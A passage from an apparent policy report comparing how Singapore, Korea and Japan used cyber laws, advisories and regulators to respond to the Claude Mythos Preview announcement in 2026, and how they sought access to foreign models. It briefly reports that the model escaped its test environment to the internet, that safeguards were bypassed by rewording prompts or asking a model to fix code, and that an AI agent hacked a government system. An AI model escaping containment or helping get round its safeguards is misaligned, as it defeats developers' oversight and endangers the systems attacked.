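| Cybersecurity Act: directions | Owners of critical information infrastructure | Action against a threat, compliance with a standard, or an audit | The same day, if the authorities skip the usual notice |
| Cybersecurity Act: emergency measures | Any person or organisation the minister names | Measures or information needed to counter a serious and imminent threat | Once the minister signs a certificate |
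| Monetary Authority's notices | Banks and other financial firms | Compliance with rules on security, recovery and reporting | At once for existing duties, usually months for new ones |
| Broadcasting Act | Social media services and internet providers | Blocking of seriously harmful content for users in Singapore | By the deadline in each direction |
| Online Criminal Harms Act | Online services, app stores and internet providers | Removal or blocking of content, accounts, sites and apps linked to listed crimes | By the deadline in each direction |

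Directions under the Cybersecurity Act are the most obvious tool if a new model threatens essential services. The Commissioner of Cybersecurity, who heads the Cyber Security Agency (CSA), can direct the owner of a power or hospital system on how to deal with a threat. The commissioner normally gives the owner notice and a chance to respond, but can skip this step when it is impractical. Ignoring a direction without a reasonable excuse is an offence. The commissioner can therefore issue a direction within hours, but the owner may need weeks to carry it out, especially if the software's maker has not yet released a fix.

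The authorities prefer to start with advice. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) told Parliament that officials advise owners of nationally important systems to repair and strengthen them when there is credible evidence of a material risk. CSA can "direct and enforce action where necessary". It was also reviewing the owners' obligations because attackers now move faster. The authorities' response to Mythos Preview in April and May also relied largely on meetings and letters.

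The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issues notices that are legally binding, unlike its guidelines. One notice requires banks to repair software flaws within a time that matches the risk. If a new model lets attackers exploit flaws within hours instead of weeks, the risk rises and banks must act sooner, without MAS having to amend the notice. The drawback is that a bank and MAS may disagree about how quickly a flaw must be repaired, which a fixed deadline would prevent. Another notice does set a fixed deadline, requiring banks to tell MAS within one hour of discovering a serious incident.

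MAS can also act against a single bank. On 1 November 2023, it barred DBS, Singapore's largest bank, from making non-essential changes to its computer systems for six months. The order came 18 days after an outage, but DBS had suffered several earlier failures that year, so MAS already knew the problem well. MAS could probably issue a similar order to make a bank postpone using a new AI model it could not control.

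### Whether any of these laws reach a foreign developer

The Cybersecurity Act's ordinary directions and the MAS notices bind organisations that own important systems or provide financial services. They bind a foreign developer only if it owns such a system or runs a financial business in Singapore.

The online harms laws reach further. In September 2025, the police used the Online Criminal Harms Act to order Meta, the American owner of Facebook, to strengthen its measures against impersonation scams by the end of the month. Meta faced a fine of up to 1 million Singapore dollars if it did not comply and had no reasonable excuse. Singapore can therefore give a foreign technology company a binding order with a deadline of days, at least when the company has many users there and the order concerns a crime listed in the Act's schedule.

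This law is poorly suited to a new frontier model. The police could act against a website that sells hacking services based on the model, because the law covers hacking. But it would be much harder to describe the model itself as criminal activity, since it is general-purpose and has many lawful uses. Even if the authorities blocked the model in Singapore, an attacker abroad could still use it against Singaporean systems. The Broadcasting Act is no better suited, because it deals with harmful posts and videos.

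The emergency power in the Cybersecurity Act has the widest wording. Because the minister can name "any person or organisation", a certificate might require a developer's Singapore office to provide information about a model that attackers are using, or to suspend certain accounts. The developer could object that the threat comes from the attackers, or that the local office has no access to the information. The power also requires a serious and imminent threat, and announcing an impressive model does not clearly create one.

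None of these laws gives the government a routine power to examine a frontier model before release, and none lets it delay a release worldwide. The emergency power could apply to a developer in a crisis, but the government would be relying on untested legal arguments with few days to spare.

### The case for having no general AI law

In June 2023, Lee Wan Sie, a director at IMDA, told CNBC that Singapore was not then looking at regulating AI. The government has since given several reasons for relying on tools and existing laws, some stronger than others.

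One argument against binding duties is that nobody yet knows how to test AI well enough to write the requirements into law. The foundation describes the science of AI testing as "nascent", and the starter kit's frequent caveats support this. As in Japan, this is a better reason for keeping technical detail out of a statute than for imposing no duties. Parliament could require a developer to notify the government of a dangerous capability, or to give officials access for testing, without waiting for perfect tests.

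The government also argues that AI often makes familiar dangers worse instead of creating new ones. In its answer of 5 May, MDDI called AI-enabled cyber risk an amplification of an existing systemic risk and described Mythos Preview as part of a continuum. If so, the natural way to respond is through the laws that already protect banks and power stations. Law minister Edwin Tong said in July that the government no longer drafts laws only for today's technologies, and gave laws against fake news and cybercrime as examples (CNA, *Singapore laws must keep pace with technologies yet to be invented*, 2026).

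This argument works well for defending systems, because a law that requires a bank to repair dangerous flaws applies whether a person or a model found them. It works less well for early warning, because the developer is the first to know what its model can do, and the laws for banks and power stations don't require the developer to tell anyone in Singapore.

Singapore also has a small market and wants to attract AI companies, and a developer could withhold a product rather than accept special rules. Teo has said that no country can deal with AI safety alone. The order to Meta suggests that the government has more influence than this implies over companies with a large local business, but it would have much less over a company that had released its model only to partners in the United States.

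Voluntary tools also appeal least to the companies that most need them. The starter kit probably raises standards among companies that already want to do well, such as a careful bank that tests its chatbot and corrects the faults. But a careless bank can skip the tests or set an easy pass mark, and a government facing an emergency has to worry more about companies like that.

### A change of tone in 2026

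In a post on 17 September, 163 days after the Mythos announcement, Teo compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations keep passengers safe. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," Teo wrote (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). The minister gave no date. The post cited existing work, including AI Verify, the AI Safety Institute, the voluntary frameworks and IMDA's annual scientific forum, which produced a list of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus.

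Aviation is a useful comparison because Singapore regulates aircraft that it does not build. In March 2019, it suspended Boeing 737 MAX flights into and out of the country two days after a fatal crash in Ethiopia and a day before the American regulator grounded the aircraft. It could do this without any power over Boeing. A similar power over AI could let the government suspend the use of a suspect model in Singapore within days. The comparison does not hold for cyberattacks, because a model suspended in Singapore, unlike a grounded aircraft, could still do harm there from abroad.

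Teo went further on 2 October and called AI companies' own safeguards insufficient. CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026) reports that malicious users can avoid content filters and identity checks by turning to openly available models. This was a clear criticism of relying on developers' goodwill, but open models are also a problem for regulation, because an order to one company can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

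Pressure also came from Parliament, where at least three members filed questions after news that an AI agent had hacked an Australian government system in June (AsiaOne, *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'*, 2026). The ministry replied that nobody had reported such an attack by an unsupervised agent on a Singapore government agency, and that it was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 6 October 2026). On 7 October, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said that the government was reviewing its frameworks for autonomous agents and running its own trials (CNA, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, 2026).

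On 4 November, another senior minister of state, Jasmin Lau, told Parliament that Singapore was working with industry, regulators and foreign partners on safeguards and standards for AI agents. Lau was responding to a motion by MP Tin Pei Ling on a national digital identity infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026).

These statements are a real change from 2023, when the government was not considering regulation, and from May, when the ministry stressed continuity. But none of them commits the government to a bill, and "safeguards" could mean another voluntary framework. The emphasis on high-risk uses suggests that any new duties would fall first on the companies that deploy AI. Such duties could make hospitals and banks more careful with a powerful new model, but its developer would still not have to warn Singapore before releasing it.

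## The response to Claude Mythos Preview, April to July 2026

Japan, Korea and Singapore faced a real capability jump before Singapore's ministers began to talk of stronger safeguards. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the news reached all three countries the same day. None of their governments could use the model at first, so officials had to act on what Anthropic and foreign evaluators had published.

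The three governments responded mainly with warnings. On the public record, none of them issued a binding order to a company over Mythos Preview between April and July, or passed a law because of it. The table lists the main steps, with days counted from the announcement. Meetings and task forces appear as coordination because they are not warnings, assessments, orders or laws.

| Date | Day | Country | Action | Kind |
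|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April | 6 | Singapore | Cyber agency issues a technical alert | Warning |
| 14 April | 7 | Korea | Science ministry holds emergency meetings and asks about 30,000 companies to check their security | Warning |
| 15 April | 8 | Singapore | Cyber agency publishes an advisory for all organisations | Warning |
| 17 April | 10 | Singapore | Monetary Authority advises financial institutions | Warning |
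| 24 April | 17 | Japan | Finance minister meets the central bank, large banks and the stock exchange | Coordination |
| 30 April | 23 | Korea | Science ministry issues guidelines for companies and their chief executives | Warning |
| 5 May | 28 | Singapore | Commissioner of Cybersecurity writes to the boards of infrastructure owners | Warning |
| 13 May | 36 | Korea | National Security Office sets up a joint response team | Coordination |
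| 14 May | 37 | Japan | Financial working group meets for the first time | Coordination |
| 18 May | 41 | Japan | Government adopts Project YATA-Shield and warns infrastructure operators | Warning |
| 22 May | 45 | Japan | Financial regulator asks institutions to take short-term measures | Warning |
| 22 May | 45 | Korea | Financial regulator presents plans to ease network separation | Relaxation of a rule |
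| 24 May | 47 | Korea | Government analyses 88 software flaws and issues a notice on two | Assessment and warning |
| 29 May | 52 | Korea | Science ministry announces a plan with checks on about 1,200 organisations | Coordination |
| 19 June | 73 | Japan | Government publishes a draft of the second AI Basic Plan | Soft law |
| 28 July | 112 | Singapore | Monetary Authority and banks announce a task force | Coordination |

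Singapore and Korea began warning companies within about a week. Japan took 41 days to issue a government-wide warning, although its industry minister had discussed the problem with infrastructure operators on 1 May. *今話題の Claude Mythos 騒動をまとめる*, a review for the Daiwa Institute of Research (坂本, 2026), dates the first visible moves by Japanese officials to the second half of April. By then, British and American evaluators had published their own findings on the model.

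The delay probably did Japan little harm, because Anthropic had limited the model to about 50 organisations. If Anthropic had let anyone download it, attackers could have used it for almost six weeks before Japan's warning.

### Singapore's advisories and the letter of 5 May

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) had little information of its own about the model. Its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) said that frontier models can "reportedly" cut the time needed to find and exploit a software flaw from months to hours. CSA saw no sign that anyone was misusing this ability. It told organisations to fix serious flaws in any system connected to the internet, require a second proof of identity from administrators, and take poorly protected test systems offline. Its longer-term advice included dividing networks into segments so that an intruder who breaks into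 one cannot easily move to another.

All of this was voluntary. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the advisory imposes no binding obligations, although it suggests what CSA regards as a basic standard.

MAS, the financial regulator, issued an advisory two days later. *MAS Advisory on AI-Driven Threats* (2026), a briefing by the compliance consultancy Waystone, names two triggers for the advisory: Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4-Cyber, an OpenAI model adapted for defensive security work. MAS wanted financial institutions to check whether they could fix flaws as fast as AI could now find them, and whether they had enough security staff. If no fix existed yet, they should consider "virtual patching", which means blocking the kind of traffic that would exploit the flaw. MAS also met the chief executives of the major financial institutions some time before 5 May.

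On that day, the Commissioner of Cybersecurity, David Koh, wrote to the boards and senior leaders of every owner of critical information infrastructure. The letter asks boards to commission a review of whether their defences are still adequate. Oh (2026), in *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats; boards told to own risks*, sets out what the review should cover:

- whether risk assessments take account of attackers who use AI
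- whether the organisation knows all its critical systems and its dependence on suppliers
- whether it repairs flaws and responds to incidents fast enough
- whether it controls its own use of AI tools
- where AI could strengthen its defences

Managers are then expected to draw up plans to close any gaps and to spend more on security if they need to.

Press reports differed on whether this was an order. According to The Online Citizen's *CSA orders critical infrastructure owners to review cybersecurity as AI threats escalate* (2026), Singapore had "directed" the owners to conduct urgent reviews. Galvez (2026) used the same word in *Singapore mobilizes whole-of-country response to frontier AI cyber threats*. Oh wrote that CSA was "urging" the owners to act, and Computer Weekly's *CSA: Take AI cyber threats to the boardroom* described an open letter that urged them to do so.

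The milder wording fits the official record. MDDI, the digital ministry, told Parliament on 5 May that the letter set out "clear expectations", and separately mentioned that CSA could direct owners where necessary. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA’s Initiatives to Strengthen Singapore's Cyber Defences Amid an AI-Driven Threat Landscape* (2026), published on 30 June, calls the document an open letter and refers to its "recommendations". None of these accounts mentions a deadline or the offence of ignoring a formal direction, so Singapore almost certainly used no statutory power. Owners still had good reason to take the letter seriously, because Koh could follow it with a direction at any time.

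CSA requires every infrastructure owner to obtain the Cyber Trust mark, a certificate of good security practice, by the end of 2027. Mythos did not prompt the move towards mandatory certification, which Baker McKenzie had described on 31 March, a week before Anthropic's announcement.

Singapore gave telecommunications companies extra attention because the spy group UNC3886 had attacked all four major operators in 2025. *Operators of critical services in S'pore must urgently raise defences* (Sun, 2026) reports that the telecommunications regulator, IMDA, had sent the companies its own advisory by 9 May. The advisory, which was again voluntary, recommended that they revise their risk models and emergency plans for faster and more complex attacks.

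### Korea acted without its AI law

On 14 April, the National Security Office in Korea's presidential office issued the country's first orders, telling ministries to begin an emergency response covering the public, private and military sectors. Digital Today reports that the Ministry of Science and ICT met security chiefs from the three telecommunications operators and the main internet platforms at 2 p.m., and AI security specialists at 5 p.m. The ministry also urged companies' chief information security officers to run urgent checks and report any unusual AI-based attacks to the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA).

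That request went to about 30,000 companies, according to a later Digital Today report. On 30 April the ministry issued further guidelines and a set of rules for chief executives. In May the National Security Office formed a team of technical experts from several ministries to share information about flaws and coordinate repairs (OECD's *South Korean Government Launches Joint Response Team for AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats*).

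Korea's most specific warning came on 24 May. By then, Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 16,000 flaws, but most were still secret. Korean officials analysed 88 that had become public, found two that affected Korea, and issued a notice about them. Jin-ho Lee reports in *Government launches public-private response system for hacker-grade AI cyber threats* that the government also asked 28,000 security officers to strengthen their preparations. A notice about specific flaws is far more useful to a busy engineer than general advice to repair everything quickly. But it depends on others disclosing the flaws first, and the 88 were only about half a percent of the total.

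The ministry's plan of 29 May turned these emergency steps into a longer programme. About 1,200 organisations are to list their computer systems and find and repair the flaws in them. The ministry responsible for each sector will supervise the work. The organisations include owners of critical communications infrastructure, large financial and energy companies, leading hospitals and major private universities. KISA is to run a new centre that collects reports of flaws and distributes repairs. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Launch Joint Public-Private System for AI Cyber Threats* reports that the science ministry will run a central situation room and other ministries will run their own. Smaller companies are to get a web tool for checking their security.

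Korea's AI Basic Act appears to have played no part in the country's response. It had been in force for 75 days when Anthropic announced the model, and the science ministry, which enforces it, also led much of the cyber response. Yet accounts of the ministry's actions on 14 April, 30 April and 29 May mention no power under the Act. The Act gave the ministry few powers it could have used, because a model's skill at hacking is not a violation and the grace period was in effect. When ministry officials met Anthropic in May, they requested information about software flaws rather than demanding it.

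Older security rules had more influence on the response. The 1,200 organisations include companies that must already have a certified information security management system. The checks may therefore have some legal force for those companies, but press accounts of the plan do not name a statute or a penalty.

### An exception for Korean banks

Korea's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission, formed a task force in April with other authorities and security officers from across the industry. Its main contribution was to relax the network separation rule, which requires financial companies to keep their internal systems apart from the internet. The rule makes break-ins harder, but it also makes it hard for a bank to use an AI model that runs on someone else's servers, even to look for flaws in the bank's own software.

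According to the Financial Services Commission's *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector to Boost Innovation* (2026), 49 companies can apply for the exception because they have at least 10 trillion won in assets and 1,000 regular staff. Experts review each applicant's security and its ability to manage AI. Successful applicants receive a no-action letter, in which the regulator promises not to enforce the rule against them for one year. The letter covers only AI and online software used in cyber defence. The companies must follow substitute security rules and report to the government what they learn about advanced models and the attacks they make possible.

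The regulator planned to finish reviewing about 10 companies in June or July, another 10 to 20 in August and September, and the rest by the end of the year. Even if the reviews stayed on schedule, only about a fifth of the eligible companies would have had permission by the end of July. Other companies could get help from the industry's security institute, which could take up to 17 before the end of July.

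This was the only step in the table designed to change what individual companies could lawfully do, and it removed a restriction. It could also improve the government's knowledge, because the reports would come from companies that had tried advanced models on real banking systems.

The regulator also promised reduced penalties, or none, for minor failures caused by active repair work, provided that the company restored service promptly and protected its customers. A hurried repair can crash a banking system, so a bank that expects punishment for an outage may delay the repair. Singapore's order against DBS in 2023, which followed repeated outages, shows that banks have reason to fear punishment. Singapore's government recommended rolling out repairs in stages, with a tested way to reverse them, but its reply to Parliament did not offer similar leniency.

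### Japan's financial working group

Japan's response began with its banks. On 24 April Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama met the governor of the Bank of Japan, the heads of the three largest banks, the stock exchange and an official from the National Cybersecurity Office. In the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), Katayama called AI-enabled attacks a threat "already upon us" and said that disruption could spread through the connected financial system faster than in other industries. The banks said there were limits to what each could find out alone. Katayama proposed a working group, which she called a Japanese version of Project Glasswing for finance, and the others agreed.

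When a reporter asked whether the group would consider restricting AI, Katayama replied that this was undecided and that it was unclear whether restrictions were possible. A future model might be available to everyone, like the free operating system Linux, and the same abilities could help defenders. Katayama also declined to set a target date, because another model might appear before the group finished.

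The group first met 20 days later. Japan's Golden Week holidays may explain some of the delay. Okasaka counted 36 members, including banks, the Bank of Japan and the Japanese subsidiaries of Anthropic and OpenAI. On 20 May the group discussed a severe case in which attackers use the model to find more flaws than a bank can repair. One proposal was to shut down the affected systems, according to *Japan Eyes Financial System Shutdown in Mythos Attack*.

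On 22 May, the Financial Services Agency turned the group's work into a request to all the institutions it supervises. According to MLex's *Japan's financial sector urged to prepare for AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), the request was that institutions decide which critical systems to protect first and assign more people to installing software patches. The agency and the Bank of Japan took 45 days to give financial institutions detailed written advice, compared with ten days in Singapore. The extra time allowed the Japanese advice to draw on discussions with the banks, their software suppliers and the model's developer.

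### Project YATA-Shield

Japan responded with Project YATA-Shield, a government-wide package of measures that ministries adopted on 18 May at their first joint meeting on the subject. The name stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI" and alludes to the *Yata no Kagami*, a mirror in Japanese tradition, because the government wanted to see the threat accurately before responding to it. A health ministry presentation, *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, lists warnings to infrastructure operators, government bodies and software vendors.

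Including vendors is important because a hospital cannot install a repair until someone has written it. YATA-Shield asks vendors to use advanced AI to find flaws before they release a product, and to produce early repairs for software already in use. It also provides for closer work with foreign governments and large technology companies, technical support from Japan's AI Safety Institute, staff training, and better protection of the government's own systems. The financial sector is to go first and serve as a model for other sectors.

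The National Cybersecurity Office and eight other government bodies issued the joint notice to infrastructure operators. They asked managers to treat security as a necessary investment and to have the basics in place, such as lists of equipment, access controls and backups. They also advised operators to decide in advance how to rank flaws, because many might need repair at once. The notice cited AISI's tests of Mythos Preview in support of these basics, and referred to American guidance on keeping essential services running while cut off from outside networks. CSA published Singapore's first advisory only eight days after the announcement, so it had less outside work to draw on.

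On 31 July the Japanese government's cybersecurity headquarters, which the Prime Minister chairs, adopted common security standards for infrastructure in 16 sectors. *「重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準」等を決定* (清水 and 石川, 2026) gives October as the expected start date. The standards tell ministries what to include in each sector's safety standards and mention attacks that AI has made faster and larger. The government had invited comments on a draft in April, so the work must have begun before Mythos Preview became a political issue. The 115 days from Mythos Preview to adoption therefore don't measure how quickly the government responded.

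The draft AI Basic Plan of 19 June made the cyber threat part of general AI policy. According to Computer Weekly, it called for continued alerts to infrastructure operators and inspections of important government systems. It was the only document in the table based on a general AI law, the AI Promotion Act, which requires the plan. For the other actions, all three governments relied on their cyber agencies and financial regulators.

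### What organisations had to do, and whether they did it

The governments chose different audiences and asked for different things.

| | Singapore | Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widest audience | All organisations | About 30,000 companies | Infrastructure operators, government bodies and software vendors |
| Priority group | Infrastructure owners in 11 sectors | About 1,200 organisations | Financial institutions |
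| Main request to that group | A review commissioned by the board | A list of systems, checks for flaws, and repairs | Protection of critical systems first, with more staff for repairs |
| Announced follow-up | CSA works with owners on its recommendations | Ministries check each sector | Ministries check infrastructure operators' progress |

Singapore addressed its request to boards, which control budgets. A security team may know what to repair but lack the staff to do it, so a letter to the board can achieve more than another technical advisory. But Singapore asked for a review, which comes before any repair, and a board that commissions one in May may still be waiting for the results in July. Korea asked its priority group to make the repairs. Its wide mailing of 14 April was less demanding, because a security officer could satisfy it with a quick check.

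Much of the technical advice was the same everywhere. 坂本 argues that nobody has found a decisive defence. If a patch exists, a company should test and install it quickly. If a flaw is public and has no patch, the company can only block suspicious traffic, disconnect the system or wait. A company that doesn't know which free software components its systems contain may not realise that a public flaw affects it, so all three governments told organisations to list what they have.

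Little is known about compliance. None of the announcements from April to July includes a count of completed board reviews, repaired systems or companies that ignored the advice. Korea promised checks by sector, and Japan's notice asked operators to cooperate with checks on their progress. CSA reported on 30 June that it had begun specialised training for security staff in critical sectors and would continue to work with owners on the letter's recommendations. These statements describe government activity, and organisations may have done much more or much less than officials asked.

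Japan also had trouble knowing whom to check. 清水 and 石川 explain that the older action plan for infrastructure security covered whole sectors without naming each operator, which made progress hard to evaluate. Under the new standards, ministries are to name the operators. Singapore started from a better position because its Cybersecurity Act already places duties on particular owners of critical systems. Having to work out which operators to warn delays a government's first response, and it takes even longer to learn the result.

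### Complaints about speed and questions about triggers

By 28 April, Korean lawmakers were pressing their government to move faster, according to Jenny Lee (2026), in *South Korea steps up cyberdefenses after Anthropic Mythos raises alarms*. Korea had been among the quickest to warn companies, so the complaint must have been about what followed the warning. The science ministry was already preparing consulting help for companies and emergency guidelines, which it issued on 30 April. Asia Business Daily's *Experts Unite in Calling for Urgent National-Level AI Security Infrastructure* reports that experts at a meeting in Seoul on 23 April had gone beyond guidelines and called for national infrastructure and legal reform. The plan of 29 May dealt with infrastructure better than with legal reform.

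In Japan the pressure came from inside the ruling party. Masaaki Taira, who leads the Liberal Democratic Party's cybersecurity headquarters, gave Prime Minister Takaichi a proposal for stronger measures on 14 May. Takaichi agreed that finding flaws was "a race against time" and promised concrete measures, as Jiji Press' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"* reports. The government adopted YATA-Shield four days later. Nine government bodies could hardly have agreed on such a package from scratch in that time, so the proposal probably helped finish work already under way. Jiji Press' *Japan’s Mythos Response “Must Involve Big Tech”* (2026) reports that Taira also demanded that the government bring in the American technology companies. YATA-Shield provided for their involvement but could not compel it.

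In Singapore's Parliament, Saktiandi Supaat asked which early-warning indicators or triggers the government was developing. MDDI replied that officials talk to technology companies about new capabilities, CSA watches for attacks in progress, and the government scans for exposed systems. It named no test result or other event that would require anyone to act. Without such a trigger, officials are free to use their judgement, but nobody outside the government can tell whether they have reacted too late.

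Another member, Louis Chua, asked how the government could assess a model it could not use. The ministry replied that it relied on published evaluations, threat intelligence and conversations with AI companies. During those weeks, Japan and Korea also relied on other people's tests to learn what the model could do. Korea assessed the model's consequences by analyzing 88 flaws, which did not require access to the model.

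On 5 May, Singapore's government gave two accounts of how much had changed. MDDI told Parliament that Mythos Preview was part of a continuum, but Koh wrote in the letter that frontier AI had "materially shifted the cyber security baseline" within a month. Both statements can be true if capability rose gradually and defenders failed to keep up. But a company that heard only the ministry's statement might see less reason for an emergency review than one that read the letter.

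坂本 shares some of the ministry's doubts about singling out one model. The review notes that attackers had already used an earlier Claude model for hacking by bypassing its safeguards, and that a comparable OpenAI model followed Mythos Preview within about a month. It also reports doubts about how many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found were serious. 坂本 concludes that companies should prepare for every future model. This supports permanent improvements such as Korea's centre for software flaws, but it does little to show that the early warnings were unnecessary, because a rival's model arriving within a month leaves companies less time to make repairs.

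### How much depended on existing cyber agencies

Japan, Korea and Singapore already had agencies that could send warnings. Singapore's CSA had existed since 2015 and had worked with telecommunications companies during the 2025 attack, in what it calls the country's largest joint response to a cyber incident. *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at STACK x Cybersecurity Conference* (Tan, 2026), a speech given in April 2026, described plans to share secret intelligence and detection tools with infrastructure owners. The government had presented those plans to Parliament the month before. In Korea, KISA already took reports of attacks, and the science ministry had contact details for tens of thousands of security officers. Japan had a National Cybersecurity Office and an established route for passing information through ministries to companies.

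Their advice was ready as well, because most of it was ordinary good practice. It also reached people who could act on it.

A jump in biological skills would be harder to handle this way. Suppose a developer announced that its model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. Health authorities can alert hospitals, but their alert systems are mostly for detecting and containing outbreaks, and nobody would be ill yet. A hospital could do little except check its supplies. The first warnings would need to go to laboratories, companies that sell synthetic DNA, and the developer itself. Vaccines, the closest equivalent to a software patch, could take months or longer. Japan's health ministry took part in the response to Mythos Preview, but as the regulator of hospitals' computer systems, and its cybersecurity office presented the measures.

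Losing control of a model would leave even fewer people to warn. The Mythos announcement included an example of this risk. 坂本 recounts that the model escaped Anthropic's closed test environment and reached the internet. Neither CSA's advisory nor the Japanese joint notice discusses the escape. Both treat the model as a tool that criminals might use, which is understandable because their readers run banks and power stations and cannot influence how Anthropic contains its models.

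The AI safety institutes are the obvious choice to take up such a problem. Korea's institute discussed cooperation on model safety with Anthropic in May (Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues*), and YATA-Shield gave Japan's institute a supporting role in handling software flaws. The institutes could ask Anthropic what had happened and how it had tightened its controls, but they could not require an answer.

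The policy documents that followed had the same emphasis. The opening chapter of the second Basic Plan, from Japan's Cabinet Office, calls for general governance of AI's technical, social and security risks, but the plan tells organisations what to do only about cyberattack. The November outline of Japan's amending bill does cover both of the other dangers. Until such a law is in force, a government facing either danger could hold an emergency meeting within a week, as Korea did on 14 April, but it would first have to work out whom to invite.

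## Access to foreign models and early warnings

A government that cannot run a new AI model has to judge it from other people's reports. The developer knows the most, but it chooses which results to publish and when. It might exaggerate to attract customers, or play down a danger to avoid new rules, and an official who has only the press release can't tell which. Japan, Korea and Singapore were all in this position when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The developers they depend on are mainly American, so the three governments need the consent of a foreign company and the tolerance of the US government to get access.

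Officials can get some independent evidence by testing a weaker model that anyone can buy. Korea's internet security agency, KISA, did this with Claude Opus 4.7, according to DigitalToday. With one company's permission, KISA staff used the model to attack a service the company was running. They got past the website's login, had the AI generate a new password, and entered an account. They found seven flaws, which the company fixed within days. Choi Woo-hyuk, a senior official at the science ministry, told reporters on 8 May that the AI had taken about ten minutes to do work that would take an expert days by hand. KISA also found that users could get round the model's safeguards by rewording their prompts.

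The test indicated the minimum that Mythos Preview could do. If a weaker, publicly sold model could break into a real service, the stronger one presumably could too, so Korean officials no longer had to rely on Anthropic's claims. But the test covered only one company's website, a small sample, and could not show how much more Mythos Preview could do.

### Three institutes that have to ask

AI safety institutes exist to do this kind of testing properly. All three countries set one up in 2024.

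| | Japan | Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | February 2024 | November 2024 | May 2024 |
| Host | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University |
| Legal basis | Government decision | AI Basic Act, which lets the science minister run an institute | Government designation |
| Right to demand a model | None | None that is clear | None |

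Korea's institute has the firmest legal basis, but the law only guarantees that the institute exists and doesn't entitle it to foreign companies' models. Britain's AISI also relies on developers' consent, and it gets models early partly because it tests them well. According to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC that most people he knows would name Britain as the leader in testing AI. Developers have a reason to work with a tester that finds problems they missed, so skilled staff may get an institute more access than a better statute would.

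Japan seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In its second AI Basic Plan, the government promises to recruit technical experts for the institute. It also wants the institute to collect and share information about AI flaws and incidents abroad, and to help share information "in times of crisis". Reports have put the staffing target at about 200, but the recruitment passage in the Cabinet Office's plan gives no number or budget, so that figure is unconfirmed. Public figures for the three institutes are too incomplete to compare their sizes fairly.

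The institutes have some shared experience from a joint test of AI agents, which they published in July 2025 with Britain and other members of the international network of safety institutes. But that experience was of little use in April 2026, when none of the three had Mythos Preview to test.

### Korea's 56 days outside Project Glasswing

Anthropic controlled access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find and fix software flaws. In April, Korea began asking to join. On 27 April the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told reporters that the government was working hard to enter Glasswing. He also signed a memorandum with Google DeepMind that day, but it did not help Korea get access to Anthropic's model.

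Lawmakers raised the matter in a committee the next day. Asia Business Daily's *'Mythos Shock' Requires National Response* quotes opposition member Lee Haemin complaining that Britain had obtained access through its institute while Korea, which wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers, had not. Vice Minister Ryu Jemyung replied that the ministry was making enquiries.

Korea made its case for access through its safety institute and KISA. By 8 May, 52 companies and institutions were in Glasswing. Choi denied that Korea was negotiating with bargaining chips, and the ministry said it had not reached the stage of discussing what to do if Anthropic refused. The AI Basic Act's rule on domestic representatives could give the ministry someone to write to, but would not entitle it to the model. On 11 May, Ryu, the institute's director and a KISA official met Anthropic's head of policy, Michael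 Sellitto. Asia Business Daily describes the meeting as a follow-up to talks in India in February between Bae and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Korea still had to wait for access, even though it had a contact at the top of the company before the model became public.

On 2 June, 56 days after the announcement, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, reportedly including Samsung Electronics, SK hynix, SK Telecom and KISA (Hong, 2026, *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls*). KISA's membership mattered most for public policy because it could pass what it learned to thousands of companies, whereas Samsung's engineers would use the model to protect their own company.

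Choi's colleague Lee Dong-hyun confirmed that some Korean organisations had joined Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for giving security specialists access to its models, but would not say how many or whether they included any government agencies.

### The American order of 12 June

Ten days after the expansion, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the version for the general public, and Mythos 5 was more capable. The letter containing the order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, early on Saturday morning in East Asia. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

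The order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and said it exposed a few minor flaws that were already public and that other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic agreed that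 governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to use a transparent process set out in statute.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have had evidence it did not share. Who was right made little difference to Korea. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that any Korean organisation had done anything wrong, and none could appeal.

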